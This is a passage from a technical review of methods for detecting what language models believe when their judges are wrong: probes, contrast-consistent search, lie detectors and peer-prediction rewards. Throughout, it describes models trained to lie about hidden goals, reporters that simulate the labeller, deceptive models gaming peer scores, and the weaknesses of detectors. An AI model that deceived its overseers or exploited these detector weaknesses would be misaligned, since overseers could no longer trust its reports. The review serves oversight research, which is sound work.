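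Some results are informative even when models are suspicious. If two copies of a model are equally suspicious, suspicion alone can't explain why one breaks its promise 87% of the time and the other 9%. They must differ in what they think they should do, and the researchers changed only the documents about the grader and the leadership. A gap of zero is much harder to interpret, because a model that tracks its judge closely might have worked out that the testers hoped to see no gap.

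## Can a model's internal states show what it believes when the judge is wrong?

A model that detects it is being tested can change its answers, but it may have less control over the computation that produces them. If it has computed the right answer but gives the judge's wrong one, the right answer should be represented somewhere in its internal states. The theorem that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty also doesn't cover methods that examine those states.

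### Linear probes

When a language model processes a text, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, for each word or piece of a word. These numbers are the layer's activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

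The h's are the activations, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and σ is the function that converts a difference in reward scores into a predicted preference. For example, if the two activations are 2 and −1, their weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the constant is −0.5, then the total is 2 and the probability is 88%.

To build a probe for truth, researchers run the model on statements such as "Madrid is in Spain" and "Madrid is in Peru". They adjust only the probe's weights, until it assigns high probabilities to true statements and low ones to false statements. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations must contain something that correlates with truth. This could be truth itself, how familiar the statement is, or whether most people would agree with it.

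Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking gives 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0.

### Searching for truth without labels

People supply the labels for such a probe, so their predictable mistakes can mislead it, just as they can mislead a reporter. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It subtracts the average activations of each group, so that the probe can't just detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, and training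 minimises the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term penalises hedging. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

CCS assumes that each question has exactly one right answer, that the model represents truth in a form a simple probe can read, and that few other features have the same consistency. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, though they described a way to choose without labels.

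They tested six models on ten datasets, but left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nearly all the datasets. On average, CCS was correct on 71.2% of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

Another of their tests is more directly relevant to judges. They began the prompt with wrongly answered questions to encourage the model to keep giving wrong answers. Most models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe was evidently not just detecting the answer the model was about to give.

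### Other features that fit the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from other yes-or-no features of a question, such as whether it has more than ten words. For any such feature, a probe that outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the feature, and the reverse for all others, brings both terms of the loss to zero, the minimum. So if CCS does find truth, something other than the loss must explain why, such as how prominent truth is in the activations. The proof doesn't show that training will find a probe for an arbitrary feature, or that a linear probe can express it.

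Their experiments made other features more prominent. When they ended each prompt about a film review with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, CCS probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of them identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

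In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but she gave no opinion on the final text. Nearly half of the CCS probes still behaved much like a human simulator, predicting the wrong answer Alice would have given when that text was about a company and doing well on other topics.

Farquhar and colleagues cautioned that these probes may not track a belief. For instance, when Alice's opinion is in the prompt, a probe could be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. That explanation doesn't work for the version about companies, which contains no stated opinion.

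*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) predicts that methods after CCS will have the same problem. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. Adding more consistency requirements therefore won't exclude these beliefs, just as consistency checks usually don't catch a forecaster who predicts the judge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes removing prominent distractions before the search. This should help with "Banana" and "Shed", but it doesn't identify which remaining feature is the model's own belief.

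### Models with a built-in wrong answer

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that can give the right answer but sometimes give a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight models separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 41 = 74.

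The most demanding test trained a probe only on the easiest quarter of questions, with Alice in the prompt, and applied it to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. This imitates the situation of developers who can check easy answers and want to know the truth about hard ones. For comparison, a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers had an average AUROC of 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt reached 0.87. The best probe in the demanding test reached 0.79, which closes about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Probes for more capable models closed more of the gap. When the questions were no harder than those in training, the best method closed 89% of it.

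In training, the correct answer was always the one the model was about to give, so a probe could have learned to detect either. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth when Bob appeared, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. So a probe can learn to track the truth even when tracking the model's output would fit the training data equally well, at least if developers choose the right layer. CCS did worse, recovering 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the data, including Bob's.

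The experiment doesn't show whether the probe found the truth or "what Alice would say", because Alice is always right and both would score the same. To distinguish them, researchers would need questions that the model can answer but Alice gets wrong. Bob's mistakes are also much cruder than those of a careful judge.

Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector to flag cases whose activations differ from those for Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, averaged over the datasets. Developers can use such a detector to identify answers they shouldn't trust, but it doesn't provide the correct ones.

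### Measurements that someone has tampered with

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses a set of automated measurements as the judge. One of its four datasets turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. In each program, a list contains a diamond, and then a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code. Three measurements check whether the hardest object in the list is as hard as a diamond, whether the shiniest is as shiny as a diamond, and whether the printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements still pass because an equally hard rock remains and the protector's code has faked the other two readings.

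The researchers had measurements for every program but could rely on them only for a trusted set of simple programs, where no tampering was possible. They trained a model to predict the measurements, which favors representing any tampering. They then tried to separate real positives, where the diamond is there, from fake ones, where it only appears to be. They judged detectors solely by AUROC on this comparison, so a detector that only predicted the measurements well got no credit.

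One technique is meant to remove information about the judge's verdict from the activations. It deletes the direction that best distinguishes "all measurements positive" from the rest, then trains a probe on the trusted programs using what remains. Another technique looks for cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests that someone tampered and partly failed. A probe trained to detect failed tampering may also detect successful tampering.

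On the vault programs, four techniques beat simple baselines such as training only on trusted examples. The search for signs of tampering also did best on stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors, though it did much worse than a probe trained on the true answers. On those stories, some probes trained only on trusted examples ranked fake successes above real ones. No technique beat the simple baselines on the fourth dataset, where the task is to tell whether a program is correct or just passes its tests. This task is the most realistic of the four, but the model was also poor at predicting the test results, so its internal states may not have contained the answers.

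### Lie detection in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent research tests whether a model is lying, that is, stating something it believes to be false. Researchers therefore need evidence of what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compared models' statements under pressure with beliefs elicited separately, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found little evidence that the models in many earlier experiments held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may just have learned to repeat the sentence. The researchers therefore trained 13 models that reason openly about a secret and then deny it. One believes that the user is female and so uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but it denies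 knowing the user's gender when asked.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on the 13 trained models. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed what the model believed.

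Fine-tuning a whole model to detect its own lies, instead of fitting a small probe, has similar problems. In Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues' *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the types of lie they were trained on, but only 0.70–0.75 on new types. The labels were also unreliable, since about a quarter changed when a stronger model reviewed the cases. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98–0.99 without fine-tuning when asked whether it had lied.

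Other researchers try to make the model itself more truthful. Anthropic's *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reported that general fine-tuning for honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. When models were asked separately whether their own statements were lies, their classifications had an AUROC of 0.82–0.88.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the best results so far in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts. In nearly all of these, the transcript itself or common knowledge shows whether a statement is false. They then tested the probes on lies that no reader could identify from the text. In one test, two models each deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one has it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts look alike, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the lies and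 3% of the honest denials.

Across eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. The researchers did about as well with a much simpler method, which was to ask each model whether it had responded truthfully and compare the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. The probe may still be more useful if a judge has also trained the model to answer that follow-up question in a particular way.

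A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses written by four open models. When each detector was allowed to wrongly flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, the most that any of them caught on any model was 47% of the lies. If one statement in 1,000 were a lie, about 21 of every 22 alarms from such a detector would be false.

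Cooney and colleagues distinguished a weak hope, that lie detectors will be useful alongside other evidence, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "this model does not have that goal" with 95% confidence. They considered the strong hope well out of reach. Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on mostly the same models, but the AUROC for one model was 0.63, so a probe's failure to detect lying is not yet good evidence that a new model is honest.

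### Has the probe found the truth or the judge's opinion?

A capable model represents both what is true and what its judge will think. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Fable 5 lost reward when researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, which is evidence that models represent what the judge will think. When the labeller is right, a probe for the truth and a probe for the judge's opinion match the labels equally well, as do the direct translator and the human simulator.

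Burns has suggested that a model will contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own belief. Farquhar and colleagues expect more such features, because representing the beliefs of many different people is useful to a model. Even if the list were short, researchers would have to identify which feature was the model's own belief, which is hard if it differs from the others only on questions that nobody can check.

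A more practical approach is to train the probe on cases where truth and the judge's opinion differ. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes distinguished the character's false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones, with AUROCs of 0.86–0.94. But only the false answers followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could separate them by detecting the instruction. When both answers followed the same instruction, the AUROC of a probe applied to the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33 on Llama 3.3 70B.

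Part of the reason was that the probes had learned to detect obedience to instructions. In one test, the model had to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. When the correct answer was in round brackets and a wrong answer was in square ones, all but one of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answer higher. The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding questions where the instructions called for a false answer. It scored 0.98 on the characters. It also scored perfectly when the prompt described someone who privately believed that 7 × 6 = 13, and of these tests, that one is the closest to a simulated judge.

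That training works only against confusions that researchers have thought of. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests for known confusions almost perfectly but scored 0.17 on the characters, so something else must have caused its errors. The method also needs questions to which the researchers know the answer and the simulated person doesn't, so they can write examples that train a probe to ignore a flat-earther's beliefs but not those of the best-informed human judge.

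Another approach keeps the words the same and varies what the model knows. In the hardest part of Liars' Bench, models deny knowing the answer to a dangerous question. The benchmark's own probe scored 0.12 there on Llama, far worse than guessing. Al Zami and colleagues put the same scripted denial after every question, then compared activations for questions the model could certainly answer with activations for questions nobody could answer, such as those about unrecorded details of real places. On two of the four models, this difference separated lies from honest denials in the same words. It barely separated them on the third and failed on the fourth. The difference may partly reflect the questions' topics, because a program given only the questions could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time.

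The pair of models with identical denials is stronger evidence. A person reading the two transcripts would have no reason to judge them differently, so a probe that tracked only what such a reader would believe could not have told them apart. But the hidden goals are easy to describe in ordinary language, and the models had learned to reason about them in words. The test therefore doesn't show that a probe could detect a belief with no human equivalent, which is the case that worries Christiano and colleagues most.

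Researchers can also use an activation oracle, introduced in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which is a language model that receives another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Its answers can be much more specific than a probe's single number. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that. The answer would then reveal no more than a person could learn by reading the text, which makes the oracle close to a human simulator. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that an oracle may be unable to put into words a concept that is present in the activations, so its failure to mention a lie is weak evidence that there was none.

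Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler experiment in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word from the model's internals, but methods that used only its outputs also worked.

All of these approaches assume the model has one belief to find. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. Their probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers, with a 2% false-alarm rate. When free users asked about the same goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The model may in some sense not believe it has the goal while talking to a free user. If so, the probe was working correctly, but an auditor who had asked as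 a free user would have missed the goal.

Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the ordinary assistant says when it has no reason to lie. This definition is reasonable for questions like the shape of the Earth, but less so where ratings have trained the assistant to repeat the raters' mistakes, because its default answer is then already the judge's. Cooney and colleagues describe a related circularity. Showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies they can already detect another way.

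### Traders and AI forecasters

People who run a prediction market can test traders' beliefs only through behaviour, for example by offering contracts with different resolvers or asking for opinions when no money is at stake. With an AI forecaster, testers can also examine the model's activations if they have access to the network. A company that enters a model in a forecasting contest could do this, but organisers who receive only the forecasts could not.

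In a test close to this situation, Hollinsworth and colleagues chose multiple-choice exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pushed it towards another answer. Their best probes of the model's activations could be used to detect almost perfectly whether the final answer matched the original belief, except on the smallest models. Replacing the hint with information about how a resolver tends to rule would test whether a forecaster reports its own belief or the verdict it expects.

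A lie detector might still not flag a forecaster that predicts the judge. If the forecaster gives a 54.5% chance that a question will resolve as "Yes" while being 90% sure that the event happened, it hasn't said anything it believes to be false. The tester would need a probe that measures the 90% directly. Most of the probes described here were trained on statements that are plainly true or false, so their outputs may not match a model's degree of confidence about an uncertain event. Testers could train a new probe on past forecasting questions, but they would have to leave out those where the resolver's verdict was in doubt, or the probe might also learn to predict the resolver.

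## Can forecasters and models be paid for the truth when nobody can check it?

Some questions never get a trustworthy verdict. For example, nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government didn't adopt. Economists have designed ways to pay people for honest answers to such questions without a judge. These methods, known as peer prediction, score each person's report by how it relates to other people's reports.

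### Two reviewers and one paper

The simplest scheme rewards people for agreeing. In a 2004 computer game, two strangers labelled the same picture and scored if their labels matched. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) illustrates the scheme's weakness with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the species does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Players are guessing the most popular answer, much as UMA's voters do.

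Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a better payment in 2005. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two reviewers read the same paper without conferring. Both know that 20% of papers are good, and that a reviewer likes 70% of good papers and 10% of bad ones. A reviewer who likes this paper therefore estimates a 64% chance that it is good and a 48% chance that the other reviewer likes it. A reviewer who dislikes it estimates a 15% chance that the other likes it.

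If the journal paid for agreement, a reviewer who liked the paper would do slightly better by claiming to dislike it. Under peer prediction, the journal instead converts each report into a forecast of what the other reviewer will say. "Like" becomes a 48% chance that the other reviewer will say "like", and "dislike" becomes a 15% chance. The journal then computes the forecast's Brier score against the other reviewer's actual report.

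A reviewer who liked the paper expects a penalty of 0.25 for saying so and 0.36 for lying. For a reviewer who disliked it, the expected penalties are 0.12 and 0.24. In both cases, lying adds (0.48 − 0.15)², or about 0.11, because the reviewer submits a forecast they don't believe. Each reviewer therefore does best by being honest if the other is honest, so honesty is an equilibrium.

In another equilibrium, both reviewers say "dislike" about every paper. Each then forecasts a 15% chance that the other will say "like", which never happens, so the penalty is only 0.02. Honest reviewers have an average penalty of 0.15, so both would gain by colluding, and the journal would learn nothing.

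Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which participants played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. A comparison group that received a flat fee was more truthful. The game showed participants what each combination of reports would earn, which made collusion unusually easy. Honesty also took no effort, which favoured the flat fee. On a question that takes hours of research, a flat fee gives people no reason to do the work.

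### The surprisingly common answer

The journal in this example has to know what the reviewers believe before they read the paper. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, removes that requirement by asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many people will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(share of people who gave it / average predicted share).

An answer earns a positive amount if it is surprisingly common, meaning more common than the group predicted on average. This average is a geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the predictions. A second part of the score rewards people for accurately predicting the share of people who give each answer.

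A talk by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, uses a puzzle to show why this can favour a correct minority. A circle of radius 1 that rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3 rotates four times before it gets back to where it started. The obvious answer is three, the ratio of the radii, but travelling around the larger circle adds a rotation. The question appeared in a US university entrance exam in 1982, and its author got it wrong.

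Suppose 30% of a group answer four and expect 30% of people to agree. The other 70% answer three and expect 5% to say four. The geometric mean of the predicted shares for four is 8.6%, so four earns ln(0.30 / 0.086) = 1.25. The mean for three is 86.7%, so three earns ln(0.70 / 0.867) = −0.21. People who see the trick can also see why others would miss it, while people who miss it expect few people to say four. An examiner using the author's answer would have rewarded the group that missed the trick.

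The general argument for honesty is that someone's own opinion is evidence of how many people share it, so whatever they believe, they should expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. An honest answer therefore has the best expected score in a large group with the same starting beliefs, provided the others are honest too. But the score depends on what people believe, so it can't show that four is correct if everyone answers three and expects everyone else to.

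The experimental evidence is hard to interpret because most studies told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the formula. This statement does seem to work, but it might have worked just as well with any other formula behind it. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people with no real money at stake said they would donate 77% of their earnings, compared with 44% when the donation was real. Among people who heard the statement about honesty, the figure was 47%.

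In another of their experiments, participants saw their scores change but were not given that statement. They claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on, which is better evidence for the formula itself. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and judged the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend using any of them in science, policy or business yet.

### Predicting other forecasters

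Reciprocal scoring is easier to explain. Forecasters earn more if their forecasts are closer to those of another group. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, first tested it on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, people recruited online forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers analysed forecasts from 1,284 of them, randomly divided into three groups:

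- 423 people competed for $100 prizes based on how close their forecasts were to the real outcomes.
- 428 competed for the same prizes based on how close they were to a panel of 17 "superforecasters", who had excelled in an earlier tournament.
- 433 could win a prize only by lottery.

The researchers measured error in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower numbers mean smaller errors. The median was −0.53 for people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for people scored against the panel and −0.34 for the lottery group. The superforecasters reached −0.87. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, people scored against the panel did slightly worse than those scored on outcomes (−0.51 compared with −0.61) but better than the lottery group (−0.32).

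These participants were openly predicting a judge, and it did little or no harm. The superforecasters were competing on real outcomes, so they had good reason to aim for the truth. Ordinary participants also didn't know where the panel would be wrong, so their best guess about its forecast was roughly their best guess about the outcome (in the earlier notation, r was close to q). If they had known that the panel always overestimated oil prices, they would have had a reason to do the same.

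Lehmann points out that this differs from the full proposal, in which two groups predict each other and nobody is scored on outcomes. Karger and colleagues tried that version in a second study in summer 2020. Two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters spent two weeks estimating US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. Each person's bonus depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median.

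The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. They expected a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, preventing more than 40,000 deaths that year.

But forecasters can agree and still be wrong. The teams also forecast total deaths without any of these new policies, and the researchers could compare those forecasts with the official count. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the official count was almost 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by late September.

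The teams may also have read the same research. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, similarly argued that it wouldn't be impressive if the forecasters' answers matched the best published study, because they could have found that study and reported its results.

Karger and colleagues acknowledged that reciprocal scoring has bad equilibria. Suppose three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, 500 million is the only one of these answers that is still an equilibrium.

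Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence that the other team won't find, such as an untranslated article. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chance is higher if they all search in the same places. In a survey after the second study, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they described the differences as small.

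### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecaster in a market in place of a second group. People make forecasts one at a time, after seeing all the earlier ones. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the final forecast, r, replaces the outcome. Someone who moved the forecast from p₀ to p earns

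r ln(p / p₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀)).

If a forecaster moves the market's probability from 50% to 70% and the market closes at 80%, they earn 0.17. If it closes at 40%, they lose 0.17.

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because if the market paid them according to a report made moments later, they could gain by misleading the next person. Much earlier forecasters have little influence on the final forecast, because many others add their own evidence in between.

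Srinivasan and colleagues proved a limit on how far a forecaster's expectation of the final forecast can differ from their own belief about the event. The limit is multiplied by 1 − δ for each later forecaster, where δ measures how informative each person's evidence is, from 0 to 1. If δ is 0.2 and every possible piece of evidence has at least a 10% chance of appearing, whether or not the event happens, the limit falls below 0.3 percentage points with 30 later forecasters.

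If a market's payout depended on its own closing price, a rich trader could manipulate it by pushing the price anywhere. Other traders couldn't count on profiting from pushing it back, because the payout wouldn't depend on the real outcome. Closing the market at a random time makes manipulation harder. If five of 100 forecasters are manipulators, one of them makes the final forecast about 5% of the time. Averaging several late forecasts would further reduce a single manipulator's influence.

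It is harder to rule out a market in which everyone just guesses what others will guess. The proposed answer is that the last forecaster has seen the most evidence, so predicting their forecast is nearly the same as predicting the truth. This argument requires forecasters to start with the same beliefs and to have evidence that is independent given the truth. Adding more forecasters doesn't remove an error they all share.

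The market has one advantage over the scheme with two reviewers. If everyone repeats the same number regardless of their evidence, nobody improves on the previous forecast, so everyone scored against the final forecast earns zero.

The design seems best suited to questions people will gradually learn more about, and it probably has little value where no further evidence will appear. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test it on real forecasters. A market could also pay people to submit evidence and use that evidence to decide the payout, but traders would then try to predict the judgment of whoever assesses the evidence.

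### Peer prediction for training language models

People have to understand a payment rule, or at least trust it, before it can affect their answers. Reinforcement learning can change a model's answers even if the model doesn't understand the rule, so a complicated rule is less of an obstacle for models.

In the method developed by Qiu and colleagues, several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert although it can be very weak, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's. The answer it reads earns

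ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer).

If reading one answer raises the expert's probability for another from 10% to 40%, the first answer earns ln 4, or about 1.39. The method repeats this for every pair of answers. Someone who knows more can help the expert predict the answers of people who know less, including their mistakes, but it is much harder for someone who knows less to help the expert predict the answers of people who know more.

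Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs about how their answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Their second theorem allows these prior beliefs to differ, but requires large groups of participants and experts whose beliefs come from the same distribution. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium.

In the training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model in training. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters. However, only one of the four copies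 of Llama that produced the answers was instructed to deceive, so most of the group was honest.

The method also identified deceptive models that ordinary judges failed to identify. Judges did worse than chance against deceptive models five to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked with experts less than a hundredth of the participants' size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the answers it reads, so a misleading answer hurts its predictions more. They found the same pattern with the question-answering model from Wen and colleagues' experiment, which had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people.

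The scores are a less reliable guide to whether an answer is correct. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19, but with a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16. An ordinary judge of that size reached 0.24. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge. Anyone using this method would first need to test the expert on questions with known answers.

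Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum as a reward in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. For each true-or-false question, they sampled a group of responses from one model while the user pressed for a particular answer. Each response included an answer and a prediction of how the group would answer. Training made the model change its answer under pressure less often (4% of the time, down from 23%) and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. This reward worked about as well as training on the correct answers.

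The model could evidently produce many of these answers already, so the method only had to make it give them consistently. Mytsyk and colleagues state that their method targets the model's own belief, which may differ from the correct answer. They treat the responses as independent samples from that belief, so taking more samples can measure the belief more precisely but can't show that it is correct.

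### When every reporter simulates the same person

Suppose two ELK reporters answer whether the diamond is safe, and it is safe half the time. Each reporter's own belief is right 95% of the time. Its prediction of the labeller is right 99% of the time, and the labeller is right about the diamond 90% of the time. If these errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, and the expert knows how reporters normally behave, the scoring formula gives the following average payments:

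| What this reporter does | The other reporter is honest | The other reporter simulates the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its own belief | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Simulates the labeller | 0.26 | 0.60 |

(The expert expects both reporters to follow the strategy named at the top of the column.)

Honesty is an equilibrium, because a reporter with an honest partner gets less reward if it simulates the labeller. Simulating the labeller is also an equilibrium, and it brings more reward, because in this example the labeller is easier to predict than the diamond. If training started with two simulators, neither would get more reward by changing on its own.

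This doesn't contradict the theorem that honesty earns the highest reward, because the theorem assumes that each participant has only one private answer and can lie only by transforming it, for instance by swapping yes and no. The simulator also has a model of the labeller, so that assumption fails. Self-resolving markets assume that people's evidence is independent given the truth. Simulation breaks this assumption too, because every simulator repeats the same labeller's mistakes.

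Qiu and colleagues' experiments on groups of deceptive models show that the danger extends beyond invented numbers. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive participants scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, a participant would on average still have gained by switching to honesty even when three of the four were deceptive. But these models had been told to deceive and presumably didn't all invent the same lies, whereas models simulating one labeller would agree much more closely.

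Peer prediction calculates payments from answers alone, so it has the same difficulty that *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* identifies for training on behaviour. A model that reports honestly gets the same reward as one that perfectly simulates the labeller wherever the labeller is right.

Models share errors even when none of them is simulating a judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

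Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number of judges and ρ is the correlation. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less information than five independent ones.

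Agreement between different models can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used it to choose among 12 answers from one strong model. On all seven benchmarks, this did better than taking that model's most common answer, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. The method works to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and it can't correct mistakes they all share.

The main proposed remedy is therefore a larger and more diverse group of reporters. In their talk, Qiu and colleagues recommend this against both collusion and withheld information, but admit that it is more of a heuristic than a robust solution. They also suggest including people in the group, which could help with errors peculiar to language models. In the hardest ELK cases, though, people have the same blind spots as the labeller, so adding them might further increase the reward for simulating the labeller. Models from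 different developers may have different quirks, but they have all learned about people from human writing and could all predict the same labeller.

Like CCS, other methods that look for a model's knowledge without labels tend to find whatever stands out most. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) used several of them to judge which political statements were factually correct. All but one method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), one such method did no better than chance when the hidden rule was to prefer poems that mentioned the sun, since nothing about the task would make a model think of that rule.

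Longer answers might help in some cases. A reporter could describe both the theft and the normal footage that a person would see, which would help the expert predict both honest reporters and simulators. But if all the other reporters were simulators, describing the theft would add nothing to the score. At least some of the others would have to be reporting the theft already, or the developers would need another source of truth, such as random audits by a trusted judge. In Karger and colleagues' first study, the panel scored on real outcomes was such a source, but in the hardest ELK cases nobody could serve as one.

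## Does a better judge solve the problem?

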